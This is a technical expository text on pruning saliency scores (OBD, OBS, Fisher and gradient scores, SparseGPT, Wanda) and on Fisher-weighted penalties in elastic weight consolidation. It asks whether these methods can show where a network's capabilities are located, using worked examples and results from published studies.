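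The obstacle is the inverse Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights. Hassibi and Stork neglected the error-weighted part of the Hessian, which leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix is an average of outer products, so they could build its inverse in one pass through the training examples, updating it after each one. The computation and memory required still grow with the square of the number of weights.

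### A worked example

Suppose a unit's output is a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights 1, 0.9 and 1. The first two inputs rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, and the third is unrelated to both. With squared error, the Hessian contains the average products of the inputs, so it could be

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1.8&0\\1.8&2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The OBD saliencies are $\tfrac12\times2\times1^2=1$, $\tfrac12\times2\times0.9^2=0.81$ and $\tfrac12\times1\times1^2=0.5$. For OBS, the inverse Hessian has diagonal entries $2/0.76\approx2.63$ for the first two weights and 1 for the third, so the first weight's saliency is $1/(2\times2.63)\approx0.19$.

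| Weight | Trained value | OBD saliency | OBS saliency | Compensation after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | second weight rises from 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.154 | first weight rises from 1 to 1.81 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

The third weight goes from least important under Optimal Brain Damage to most important under Optimal Brain Surgeon. Both methods calculate the change in loss correctly, because the loss in this example is exactly quadratic. Zeroing the first weight and leaving the rest alone raises the loss by 1, and then doubling the second weight brings the rise down to 0.19. The second weight can compensate because the second input carries most of the information in the first. No other input can replace the third, so adjusting the other weights can't make up for deleting the third weight.

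OBD estimates the effect of removing a single parameter while the others keep their trained values. OBS estimates how well the network could work without that parameter after the others are adjusted. If a network fails when a weight is removed, the failure shows only that the weight is necessary given the current values of the others, and adjusting them might restore the function.

### Redundant weights

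Deleting the first two weights together, with no compensation, raises the loss by

$$\tfrac12\left(2\times1^2+2\times0.9^2\right)+1.8\times1\times0.9=1.81+1.62=3.43 .$$

The two OBD saliencies add up to 1.81, about half the true figure, because the sum omits the cross-term. The two OBS saliencies add up to 0.34, a tenth of the true figure. Each OBS saliency is calculated as if the other weight could be adjusted to compensate, which is impossible when both are deleted.

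When used for pruning, OBS avoids this mistake because it updates the weights and the scores after every deletion. It would first delete the second weight, raising the loss by 0.154. The first weight would then grow to 1.81 and its saliency would rise from 0.19 to 3.28, so OBS would delete the third weight next. But a researcher who computes the scores only once and uses them as a map would rank the first two weights lowest, even though deleting both raises the loss by almost seven times as much as deleting the third.

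The same thing can happen to a capability with two mechanisms. If each can take over from the other, a score that allows for compensation makes both look dispensable, and a search for the most important individual parameters may miss both. To find them, the researcher has to score or ablate sets of parameters. Ilin and Richtarik (2025), in *Thanos*, derive the cost of deleting a whole set of weights from one row of a layer with the best joint compensation. For a set $Q$ the formula simplifies to

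$$S_Q=\tfrac12\,\theta_Q^\top\left([H^{-1}]_{QQ}\right)^{-1}\theta_Q ,$$

where $[H^{-1}]_{QQ}$ contains only the rows and columns of the inverse that belong to $Q$. For the first two weights it gives 3.43 again, because the third weight cannot compensate for either. Applying the formula to a given set is straightforward, but there are more than $10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 weights out of 1,000. Ilin and Richtarik therefore use a diagonal score to choose the set and the joint formula only to adjust the weights that remain.

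Interactions can also reduce the increase in loss from deleting both weights, as in the earlier example of two offsetting changes. With a cross-term of −1.8, deleting both would raise the loss by only 0.19.

Even the full Hessian reveals redundancy between two mechanisms only if both contribute to the output near the trained values. In the earlier six-parameter network, small changes to either or both of the interchangeable spelling parameters have no effect on spelling. Their second derivatives are therefore all zero, including the cross-term, even though removing both parameters destroys the ability to spell. Detecting this kind of backup would require ablating both together.

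### Do interactions matter in trained networks?

Hassibi and Stork reported that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they investigated, with many off-diagonal entries about as large as the diagonal ones. Their clearest demonstration used a nine-weight network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, OBD and OBS each deleted a different weight from the same trained network. OBS kept the error at zero without further training, but after either of the other deletions the network could not relearn XOR. When they trained the network from other starting points, magnitude pruning and OBD sometimes deleted a suitable weight, but only OBS did so every time.

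They also applied OBS to the three MONK's problems, small classification tasks built from logical rules. The pruned networks were as accurate as existing ones but used 14 weights instead of 58, 15 instead of 39, and 4 instead of 39. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues later found that OBS could further reduce the test error of networks whose training had stopped at the lowest validation error, while OBD could not.

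These networks are tiny by current standards, and the comparisons combine two advantages of OBS, which chooses better weights to remove and adjusts the rest to compensate. A recent experiment on recurrent networks suggests that compensation can account for much of the benefit. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) trained such networks on eight cognitive tasks and pruned them without retraining. They compared a version of OBS with a rule that keeps each connection with a probability $p$, based on its strength and the activity of the two units it joins, and divides the weight of each surviving connection by $p$. A connection with a 25 per cent chance of surviving becomes four times as strong if it does.

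The random rule retained more of the original performance than OBS on seven of the eight tasks. At 80 per cent pruning, performance had fallen to about chance with OBS but not with the random rule. Sampling and strengthening connections in this way also greatly improved pruning by magnitude alone. Each run of the random rule can keep a different set of connections, so the surviving function does not depend on one particular set.

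### Predicted and actual damage

Le Cun and colleagues tested their estimate on a network with 2,578 free parameters that recognised handwritten digits. They deleted parameters in order of saliency and compared the sum of the saliencies with the actual rise in the objective. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30 per cent of the parameters. After that, the estimate was too low. They explained that interactions between parameters matter more as the number of deletions grows, and that later deletions remove larger weights, for which the quadratic approximation is worse.

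Saliency ranked parameters more reliably than it predicted how much deleting them would raise the objective. Deleting parameters by saliency raised the objective much less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot. With retraining, the network performed about as well after 60 per cent of its parameters were deleted as before.

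Pruning can raise a network's loss without removing a capability, as an earlier, larger version of this network shows. The saliencies suggested that several large groups of parameters were expendable, and Le Cun and colleagues removed the entire second-to-last layer. The squared error on the training data increased tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer test digits.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, compared several scores with the measured effect of deletion in two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. They deleted feature maps instead of single weights. A feature map is the output of one filter applied across the image, and VGG-16 has 4,224 of them. They removed each map in turn, recorded the absolute change in loss, and restored the map. They calculated each score's rank correlation with these changes.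 A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Their own score needs only first derivatives. It multiplies a map's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and averages the absolute result over examples. At a minimum, the gradients of different examples average to zero but their absolute values do not, so the score stays informative. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) interprets a related gradient score as the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, though strictly it is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher.

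The table gives the correlations across all layers, with the gradient score before and after rescaling within each layer.

| Network and data | Weight magnitude | OBD | Gradient score | Gradient score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
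| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

OBD usually did much better than chance without any rescaling, but on one network it was worse than magnitude. The gradient score ordered maps well within a layer but was nearly useless for comparing maps in different layers until Molchanov and colleagues rescaled it. A claim that a capability lies mainly in certain layers depends on this comparison between layers.

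They also found that exact measurements of single deletions did not identify the best set to remove. Some deletions slightly lowered the loss when made alone, but making those first led to lower accuracy than first deleting the maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction. Deletions that were harmless or even helpful alone did damage as they accumulated.

### Many small steps

Laurent and colleagues examined the extremal and quadratic assumptions by varying how pruning proceeds. They compared four scores for a weight $\theta_q$ with gradient $g_q$ and Gauss-Newton value $G_{qq}$:

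- magnitude, $\theta_q^2$
- OBD, $\tfrac12G_{qq}\theta_q^2$
- a linear score, $|g_q\theta_q|$
- a quadratic score that keeps the gradient, $|-g_q\theta_q+\tfrac12G_{qq}\theta_q^2|$

They removed 98.85 per cent of the weights from a small fully connected network that classified handwritten digits, and 95.6 per cent from two image classifiers, VGG11 and an 18-layer residual network. They used between one and 140 steps, recomputing the scores after each step without retraining the network. When OBD removed all of these weights in one step, with no penalty on large changes, the loss diverged in all five runs. Taking more steps greatly reduced the damage for all three scores that use derivatives. Pruning by magnitude gives the same result for any number of steps, because the surviving weights do not change.

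With 140 steps and the best penalty on large changes, the training loss rose by the following amounts:

| Network | Magnitude | OBD | Linear | Quadratic with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Residual network | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

OBD fell behind on two of the networks because the first pruning step moves the network away from its minimum. After that, the gradient contains information about the next deletion, but OBD leaves it out of its score. The linear score, which has no curvature term, did almost as well as the quadratic one, so in these experiments the gradient mattered more than the curvature once the steps were small.

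Pruning in many steps improves the results, but it does not make a single saliency ranking more reliable. After 140 steps, the surviving weights result from 140 rankings, each computed for a different partly pruned network. Localisation studies typically compute one ranking at the trained values and then ablate all the selected weights at once, which is the setting in which Laurent and colleagues found the approximations least reliable.

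### What fine-tuning hides

Engineers normally retrain a network after pruning it and judge the pruning score by the final accuracy. Laurent and colleagues found that final accuracy is a poor measure of how well the score preserved the original network. The rank correlation between the rise in loss immediately after pruning and the final rise in validation error was 0.67 for the fully connected network, but only 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the residual network. In VGG11 and the residual network, the difference in training loss between magnitude pruning and the best quadratic score disappeared after retraining for one pass through the data. All four scores led to about the same final error in the residual network.

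They suggest that preserving the loss may be the wrong objective for a pruning method. For localisation, preserving the loss is closer to the right objective. Final accuracy is misleading there because retraining can rebuild a function in weights that did not carry it before, so high accuracy after retraining shows that the remaining connections can support the task but not that they were doing so before.

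### From WoodFisher to large language models

Later methods based on OBS mostly deal with the size of the inverse Hessian. WoodFisher (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) estimates the inverse from gradients. Like the quadratic score of Laurent and colleagues, it can keep the gradient term for networks that are not at a minimum.

Frantar and Alistarh's SparseGPT (2023) brought OBS to large language models by treating each layer as a separate problem. According to Ilin and Richtarik, the aim is to keep a layer's outputs as close as possible to their original values on a small sample of text. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, $\widehat W$ the pruned one and $X$ the layer's inputs on that sample, the objective is

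$$\left\|(\widehat W-W)X\right\|^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared changes in the outputs. It is exactly quadratic in the weights, with the Hessian $2XX^\top$ for every row of $W$. This matrix has one row and one column per input, which makes it small enough to invert. SparseGPT moves through the matrix from left to right, chooses weights by their OBS saliency, and adjusts the weights further to the right to compensate.

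Wanda, another method from 2023, relates to SparseGPT as OBD does to OBS, because it keeps only the diagonal of $XX^\top$. Its score is therefore the weight's magnitude times the norm of its input, $|W_{kq}|\,\|X_q\|$. *Thanos* selects weights with Wanda's score but calculates the compensation for several deletions jointly. Ilin and Richtarik report that it clearly outperforms SparseGPT and Wanda when entire columns of weights are removed.

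The layerwise objective is convenient for compression, but it isn't tied to any capability because it includes neither the correct answers nor the model's final predictions. A weight scores highly if it has a large effect on the layer's output, even if later layers don't use that part of the output. Researchers can prune a model for one domain by changing the sample, which changes the inputs $X$ and therefore the scores, but the objective still treats all of the layer's output on that sample equally.

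### Does successful pruning show localisation?

If a pruned network still performs a task and its surviving weights have kept their trained values, this is evidence that those weights are sufficient for the task. The OBS update and retraining both change the surviving weights, so neither meets this condition. Pruning gives weaker evidence that the surviving weights are necessary, since a different set might have worked as well. It gives no evidence that they are specific to the task if the saliency score comes from the loss on everything the network does.

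Hassibi and Stork also thought that the pruned MONK's networks were simple enough to recover the logical rules behind the data from the remaining weights, and that OBS might therefore make neural networks more intelligible. But the rules would describe the pruned network, whose weights OBS had repeatedly adjusted. The original network with 58 weights may have solved the problem differently.

Pruning before training provides a sharper test. *SNIP* (2018) uses the linear score $|g_q\theta_q|$ to rank every connection of a randomly initialised network on a single batch of examples, removes the lowest-scoring ones in one step, and then trains what is left. *Fishing For Cheap And Efficient Pruners At Initialization* (Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Fisher-based score for the same purpose, building on OBD's saliency and SNIP's connection sensitivity.

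At initialisation the network's predictions are random, so there is no capability to locate. The formulas still produce a ranking, and a network pruned according to it can train to good accuracy. Good accuracy after pruning is therefore not enough to show that a score has located a function. A defender of localisation could reply that the scores find connections well placed to learn the task. If so, it should matter which connections within a layer survive.

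Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested whether it matters which weights within a layer are kept by SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning. They shuffled the positions of the surviving weights within each layer, then trained the networks. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for all four methods. The scores were therefore useful for setting the proportion of weights to keep in each layer, but using them to choose individual weights within a layer added nothing.

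Su and colleagues, in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, obtained the same result with SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets. A lottery ticket is made by fully training a network, keeping only its largest weights, and resetting them to their initial values before training again. Shuffling the resulting pattern of connections within layers did not hurt performance, even though the pattern could in principle reflect where the trained network's functions lay.

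Su and colleagues also computed the masks from corrupted data, with random labels and scrambled pixels, and trained the networks on the real images. The final accuracy did not fall. With 90 per cent of the weights removed from VGG19, lottery tickets reached 93.66 per cent accuracy and SNIP reached 93.65. Su and colleagues also used a simple rule to choose the proportion of weights to keep in each layer, then drew the masks at random. These masks reached 93.77 per cent, and the full network reached 93.70.

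Laurent and colleagues found that the two image classifiers could not be retrained after random pruning over the whole network, while every informed score produced usable networks. However, the random masks did not remove the same share of each layer's weights as the other masks. This mismatch may explain part of the gap, which weakens the common comparison between random and informed pruning.

Frankle and colleagues report that shuffling does lower accuracy when magnitude pruning takes place after training. When they applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning partway through training, accuracy was higher than with pruning at initialisation, and shuffling reduced it. Su and colleagues found a method that passed their checks, and it too starts from partly trained weights. So individual positions within a layer come to matter during training, as they must if training puts functions in particular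 places. But the shuffle, like other random controls, cannot show whether those positions serve one capability or every task.

Neither group tested OBD or the diagonal Fisher score on trained networks. To support a localisation claim with either score, a researcher would have to run the shuffle on the trained network and measure the target capability before any retraining.

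## Fisher weights that protect an old task in elastic weight consolidation

Training on a new task can move a parameter to any value, not only to zero as deletion does. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which uses Fisher information to penalize changes to the parameters to which an old task is most sensitive. This penalty can preserve the old task without identifying its mechanism, so the network's ability to still do the task after training does not show that the protected parameters implement it.

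### Catastrophic forgetting

When a network that has learned task A trains only on task B, its performance on A usually collapses. This is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because task B's loss doesn't include mistakes on A, so training changes any parameter that helps with B. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, warn that the term means something different for Hopfield networks, an older model of memory, which lose the ability to recall anything once they store too many patterns. In deep networks, new learning overwrites old learning, even when the same network could have learned both tasks by training on them together.

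EWC is meant for cases where the data for task A are no longer available. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reasoned that many parameter settings perform a task equally well, so a good solution for B probably exists close to the solution for A. To find it, EWC stores each parameter's value after task A and its Fisher value $F_i$, the parameter's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix.

### From the posterior to the penalty

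The derivation treats training as finding the most probable parameters given the data. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the data for tasks A and B, with $N_A$ and $N_B$ examples, and let $\theta_A^*$ be the parameters after training on A.

1. If the two datasets are independent given the parameters, Bayes' rule gives $\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)+\text{constant}$. The first term is $-N_B$ times the average loss on B. The second term, the log of the posterior after task A, contains everything the network needs to remember about A.
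2. This posterior is too complicated to compute, so EWC expands its logarithm to second order around $\theta_A^*$. The slope is zero there because $\theta_A^*$ is the most probable setting. What remains is $-\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_A^*)^\top\Lambda(\theta-\theta_A^*)$ plus a constant, which is the logarithm of a Gaussian distribution with mean $\theta_A^*$ and inverse covariance $\Lambda$. This is the Laplace approximation.
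3. Apart from the contribution of the prior, $\Lambda$ is $N_A$ times the Hessian of the average loss on A. EWC neglects the prior, replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix and keeps only the diagonal. The Gaussian then treats the parameters as independent, and parameter $i$ has a variance of $1/(N_AF_i)$.
4. Changing the sign and dividing by $N_B$ gives the loss that EWC minimises:

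$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i}^*)^2 .$$

The derivation implies $\lambda=N_A/N_B$, but in practice researchers tune $\lambda$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that anchor the parameters to their old values, with stiffer springs for parameters that matter more to task A. Fisher-weighted merging uses the same Gaussian approximation.

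Each term of the penalty resembles the Fisher pruning score, $\tfrac12F_{qq}\theta_q^2$, but uses how far training moves the parameter instead of the size of the weight. Rescaling a parameter changes its raw Fisher value but not the penalty, because the penalty multiplies that value by the squared change in the parameter, which rescales inversely. The penalty can therefore be sound even where a map of the Fisher values alone would be misleading.

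### Two steps with two parameters

Suppose task B's loss is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-4)^2$ and both weights are 1 after task A. Their Fisher values for task A are 2 for $w_1$ and 0.4 for $w_2$, with no interaction between them. Let $\lambda$ be 1 and the learning rate be $\tfrac14$.

At first both weights are at their old values, so the penalty has no slope. Task B's loss has a slope of −2 for each weight, and the first step raises both to 1.5. The slope of task B's loss is now −1 for each weight. The penalty adds $2\times0.5=1$ for $w_1$ and $0.4\times0.5=0.2$ for $w_2$, so the total slopes are 0 and −0.8. The second step therefore leaves $w_1$ at 1.5 and raises $w_2$ to 1.7. Further steps lower $w_1$ to 1.25 and raise $w_2$ to 2.25.

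The table compares this result with ordinary training and with a uniform penalty that gives both weights the average Fisher value, 1.2. It assumes that task A's loss is quadratic.

| Training on task B | Change in $w_1$ | Change in $w_2$ | Final loss on B | Rise in loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| EWC | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

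EWC does better than the uniform penalty on both tasks because it directs the change to the weight that matters less to task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar pattern with MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random order. A uniform penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly, while EWC let it learn the new task and retain the old one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), who replicated the work under the same title, also found much less forgetting with EWC than with ordinary training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

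### Fisher overlap between tasks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked whether EWC gives each task its own weights or lets tasks share them. They scaled each task's Fisher matrix so that its diagonal summed to 1, then calculated an overlap from a standard distance between the two matrices. For diagonal matrices, the overlap is

$$\sum_i\sqrt{\hat F_{A,i}\,\hat F_{B,i}} ,$$

where the hats mark the scaled values. It is 1 if the two tasks' Fisher values are proportional and 0 if no parameter has Fisher information for both. Intermediate values can look high. With two weights, scaled values of 0.9 and 0.1 for one task and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other give an overlap of 0.6, even though each task has nine tenths of its Fisher information in a different weight.

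Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured the overlap layer by layer in a network with six hidden layers. For two similar tasks, which differed only in a shuffled 8-by-8-pixel square in the middle of the image, the overlap was high throughout the network. For dissimilar tasks, with a shuffled 26-by-26-pixel square, it was lower in the early layers but still high near the output. They concluded that the network used separate weights for the different inputs and reused the later layers because both tasks had the same ten digits as answers.

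In the first layer, however, the overlap could fall even if training had not allocated separate weights to the two tasks. A first-layer weight's gradient is proportional to its pixel's value, so if black pixels have the value zero, a weight whose pixel is always black has no Fisher information. The borders of MNIST images are mostly black, and a large shuffle moves those black pixels to new positions. The Fisher values would therefore shift even in a network with random weights. Measuring the overlap in an untrained network would show how much of the fall comes from the images alone.

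### Adding noise to the weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents to play ten Atari games in sequence. With ordinary training, an agent never learned to play more than one game. Agents with EWC learned several, but they scored less than ten separately trained networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that the Fisher estimates were partly responsible, so they tested them directly. They trained an agent on one game and added random noise to its weights while it played, drawing new noise at every time step. They compared three kinds of noise:

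- Uniform noise had the same variance for every weight.
- Inverse-Fisher noise had a larger variance for weights with lower Fisher values, which imitates the changes that EWC allows.
- Null-space noise affected only the weights to which, according to the Fisher estimate, the network's output was completely insensitive.

In every game they used, Kirkpatrick et al. found that the agent tolerated inverse-Fisher noise better than uniform noise. They took this to confirm that the diagonal Fisher is a good estimate of a parameter's importance. But null-space noise, which should have done no harm, did as much harm as inverse-Fisher noise. They concluded that they were "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". They added that the method probably underestimates parameter uncertainty, although in the Gaussian derivation a Fisher value that is too low overestimates it.

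Missing interactions probably don't explain the second result. A Fisher value is an average of squared gradients, so if it is zero, the gradient was zero in every sampled case, and the off-diagonal entries for that parameter are zero too. The harm could instead come from noise large enough to move the weights outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds. For example, a unit might stop working only when its weight falls below a threshold. The harm could also come from game situations that the sample missed, since the Atari experiments estimated each Fisher value from a hundred small batches of experience.

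The test therefore supports relying on high Fisher values more than on low ones. This matters for localisation because claiming that a small set of weights is sufficient for a task implies that the network can perform the task without the trained values of all the others.

### How implementations compute the Fisher values

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe in detail how they computed the Fisher information, and later implementations differ. Van de Ven compared five versions. The first is exact and averages over all the training examples and, for each one, over all possible labels weighted by the model's probabilities. The second reduces computation by doing the same for only 500 examples. The third draws one label per example from the model, and the fourth uses the label in the data, which gives the empirical Fisher.

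The fifth version is probably the most common, because popular continual-learning libraries use it. It adds up the gradients of a batch of examples and then squares the sum. If a parameter's gradients on two examples are 1 and −1, the average of the squares is 1 but the square of the sum is 0, so this version can miss a parameter that matters to both examples.

Van de Ven tested all five versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, splitting each dataset's ten classes into five tasks. The network had a separate output layer for each task and always received the task's identity. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, with the best $\lambda$ for each version.

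| Calculation | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 | 84.57 |
| One label drawn from the model | 99.12 | 83.77 |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.12 | 83.28 |
| Empirical Fisher, batches of 128 | 99.11 | 83.38 |
| No EWC | 85.41 | 69.53 |

On Split CIFAR-10, every version of EWC raised accuracy by about 14 or 15 points, and the versions differed by at most 1.6 points. Van de Ven regards the advantage of the exact calculation as substantial, but each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it is much less certain than the benefit of EWC itself. When computation is limited, he recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

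The best $\lambda$ varied much more than the accuracy. On Split MNIST, the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. Selecting "important" parameters by a fixed Fisher threshold could therefore give very different sets for two implementations that protect the old task equally well.

Li and colleagues took the approximation further by replacing the Fisher values in EWC with the running average of squared gradients that an optimiser already keeps during training. After they adjusted its scale, the average did slightly better than the Fisher values in all three of their continual-learning experiments.

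### Rival importance measures

Two other methods use the same kind of penalty with different importance values. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) introduced SI, which multiplies each parameter's gradient by the change in that parameter at every step and sums the results over the whole of training. The total is supposed to be that parameter's share of the fall in the loss. SI then divides it by the square of the parameter's overall change. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) measures how strongly small changes in a parameter affect the size of the network's output vector.

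Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, argues that both work because they approximate the square root of the Fisher information. His argument about SI starts from a bias that arises because SI uses the same small batch of examples to estimate the gradient and to update the parameters. If the true slope is $g$ and the batch adds a random error $\sigma$, the product of the gradient and the parameter change is proportional to $(g+\sigma)^2$, which averages $g^2$ plus the variance of the error. The variance is unrelated to the fall in the loss, yet in Benzing's MNIST experiment this bias was five to six times as large as the rest of the measure.

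Benzing then separated the two parts. The unbiased version used independent batches for the gradient and the update, and the bias-only version contained only gradient noise multiplied by the update. He also compared MAS with the Fisher information and its square root. The table gives the average accuracy after all tasks.

| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2 | 74.4 |
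| SI, bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| SI, unbiased | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| MAS | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

Removing the bias made SI perform worse, but keeping only the bias did not. With the optimiser Adam, the bias is roughly proportional to the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which Benzing treats as an approximation to the Fisher information. His theory predicts that SI will perform worse with large batches, because they have less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, SI's accuracy on Split CIFAR fell to 70.0 per cent, while a measure computed directly from the running average reached 74.4. The correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher information was about 0.9 on Permuted MNIST and nearly 1 on Split CIFAR.

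The success of all three methods is therefore not independent evidence that they have found the parameters a task depends on. It also shows that protection works even when the importance values have large errors. Taking the square root of the Fisher information reduces a hundredfold difference between two parameters to a tenfold one, yet it protected the old tasks about as well as the Fisher information itself.

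Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, emphasise how the measures differ. They argue against EWC's Fisher values because these vanish when the network is confident and correct. They also show that MAS, when computed from the logits, protects weights that produce strongly negative logits, even though those logits barely affect the prediction. As a remedy, they reverse the sign of every logit before computing the squared gradients, and they report that this clearly outperforms EWC, SI and MAS.

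Reversing the logits restores a high importance to the weights behind a confident correct answer, but it does not always remove the unnecessary protection. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and two wrong classes have logits of 0 and −5. After the reversal, the class that had the logit of −5 has a probability of 0.993, and by Liu and Chang's formula its weights get almost the same importance as the correct class's weights. The new score also no longer measures the network's sensitivity, because it describes a network that would give the opposite answers. If it still protects old tasks better than the Fisher information does, then protecting old tasks well is poor evidence that a score measures sensitivity accurately.

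### A Fisher matrix with one dominant direction

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the diagonal approximation against a full matrix in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. At high noise levels, the gradients for different examples point almost along the same line, so a single direction accounts for most of the empirical Fisher. The matrix is then approximately $c\,\mu\mu^\top$, a rank-1 matrix, where $\mu$ is the average gradient and $c$ is a number.

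Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on MNIST that was small enough to compute the full Fisher matrix. They measured each approximation's error as the size of its difference from the full matrix, divided by the size of the full matrix. The diagonal approximation's error was close to 1 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. The rank-1 approximation had a lower error at medium and high noise levels.

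An error this large is expected when many parameters interact. A rank-1 matrix that depends equally on 10,000 parameters has 100 million equal entries, and only 10,000 of them are on the diagonal, so the error from keeping only the diagonal is 0.99995. The omitted interactions matter for EWC because training changes many parameters together.

Wang and colleagues then used both approximations in EWC while a model learned to generate new classes of images. They also tried adding distillation, in which the new model learns to match the old model's outputs on images that the old model generated. The table shows how much image quality worsened, on average, between learning a task and the end of training, so lower numbers are better.

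| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal EWC | 51.1 | 81.7 | 74.4 | 34.2 |
| Rank-1 EWC | 58.3 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 41.3 |
| Distillation | 2.3 | 3.9 | 16.6 | 46.2 |
| Distillation and diagonal EWC | 5.2 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| Distillation and rank-1 EWC | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 15.2 |

Without distillation, the rank-1 penalty led to slightly more forgetting than the diagonal one on every dataset, although its matrix was more accurate. With distillation, it led to much less forgetting. Wang and colleagues explain that EWC needs a solution that suits both tasks, and that distillation guides training toward one. The comparison uses the empirical Fisher, so it shows that gradients line up in these models, but not necessarily that the true Fisher information does.

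The rank-1 penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}c\,(\mu^\top\Delta)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters. It restricts movement only along the direction $\mu$ in weight space, so changes that offset each other in the weighted sum $\mu^\top\Delta$ add no penalty. The most successful method in the table thus let any individual weight move, provided that the others compensated.

### From protecting a task to locating it

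Some evidence supports localisation. EWC outperforms a uniform penalty, which shows that it matters which parameters the penalty restricts, and the noise test shows that the Fisher values contain information about which ones matter. A defender of localisation could argue that if keeping certain weights fixed preserves a task, the task must depend on them.

But preserving a task only requires a limit on the damage. De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, measure forgetting as $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F_A\Delta$, where $F_A$ is the full Fisher matrix for task A. For a network with $n$ parameters, this is never more than $n$ times the diagonal version, $\tfrac12\sum_iF_i\Delta_i^2$. The EWC penalty starts at zero, so if training lowers the combined loss, the penalty cannot end above task B's initial loss, $L_B(\theta_A^*)$. It follows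 that

$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top F_A\Delta\;\le\;\frac{n\,L_B(\theta_A^*)}{\lambda} .$$

A large enough $\lambda$ therefore protects task A even if the diagonal misses nearly all the interactions, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. The same is true if larger numbers replace the Fisher values, even if every parameter gets the same large number. Such a uniform penalty would preserve task A without containing any information about where the task lies in the parameters. But the network would learn task B less well, so a useful test has to measure how much the network can still learn as well as how much it retains. Shuffling the Fisher values among the weights of each layer would make a stricter comparison than a uniform penalty, because it would keep the same mixture of strong and weak penalties.

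Even if a penalty passed this test, its stiffest weights might not be specific to task A. EWC computes Fisher values on task A alone, so it also protects weights that every task needs. In the earlier six-parameter network, it would protect the shared digit reader because addition needs it. It would leave the two interchangeable spelling parameters unprotected because their Fisher values are zero, so training on another task could change both and destroy spelling.

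Failures of EWC are just as hard to interpret, because the network may lose task A even when the penalty correctly identifies the parameters to which task A is sensitive. De Haan and colleagues argue that penalties on parameters fail, even with the full curvature, when the network must choose among the classes of all tasks without being told which task an input comes from. Each example from task B pushes down the outputs for task A's classes, and a penalty that depends only on the parameters cannot cancel an effect that varies with the input.

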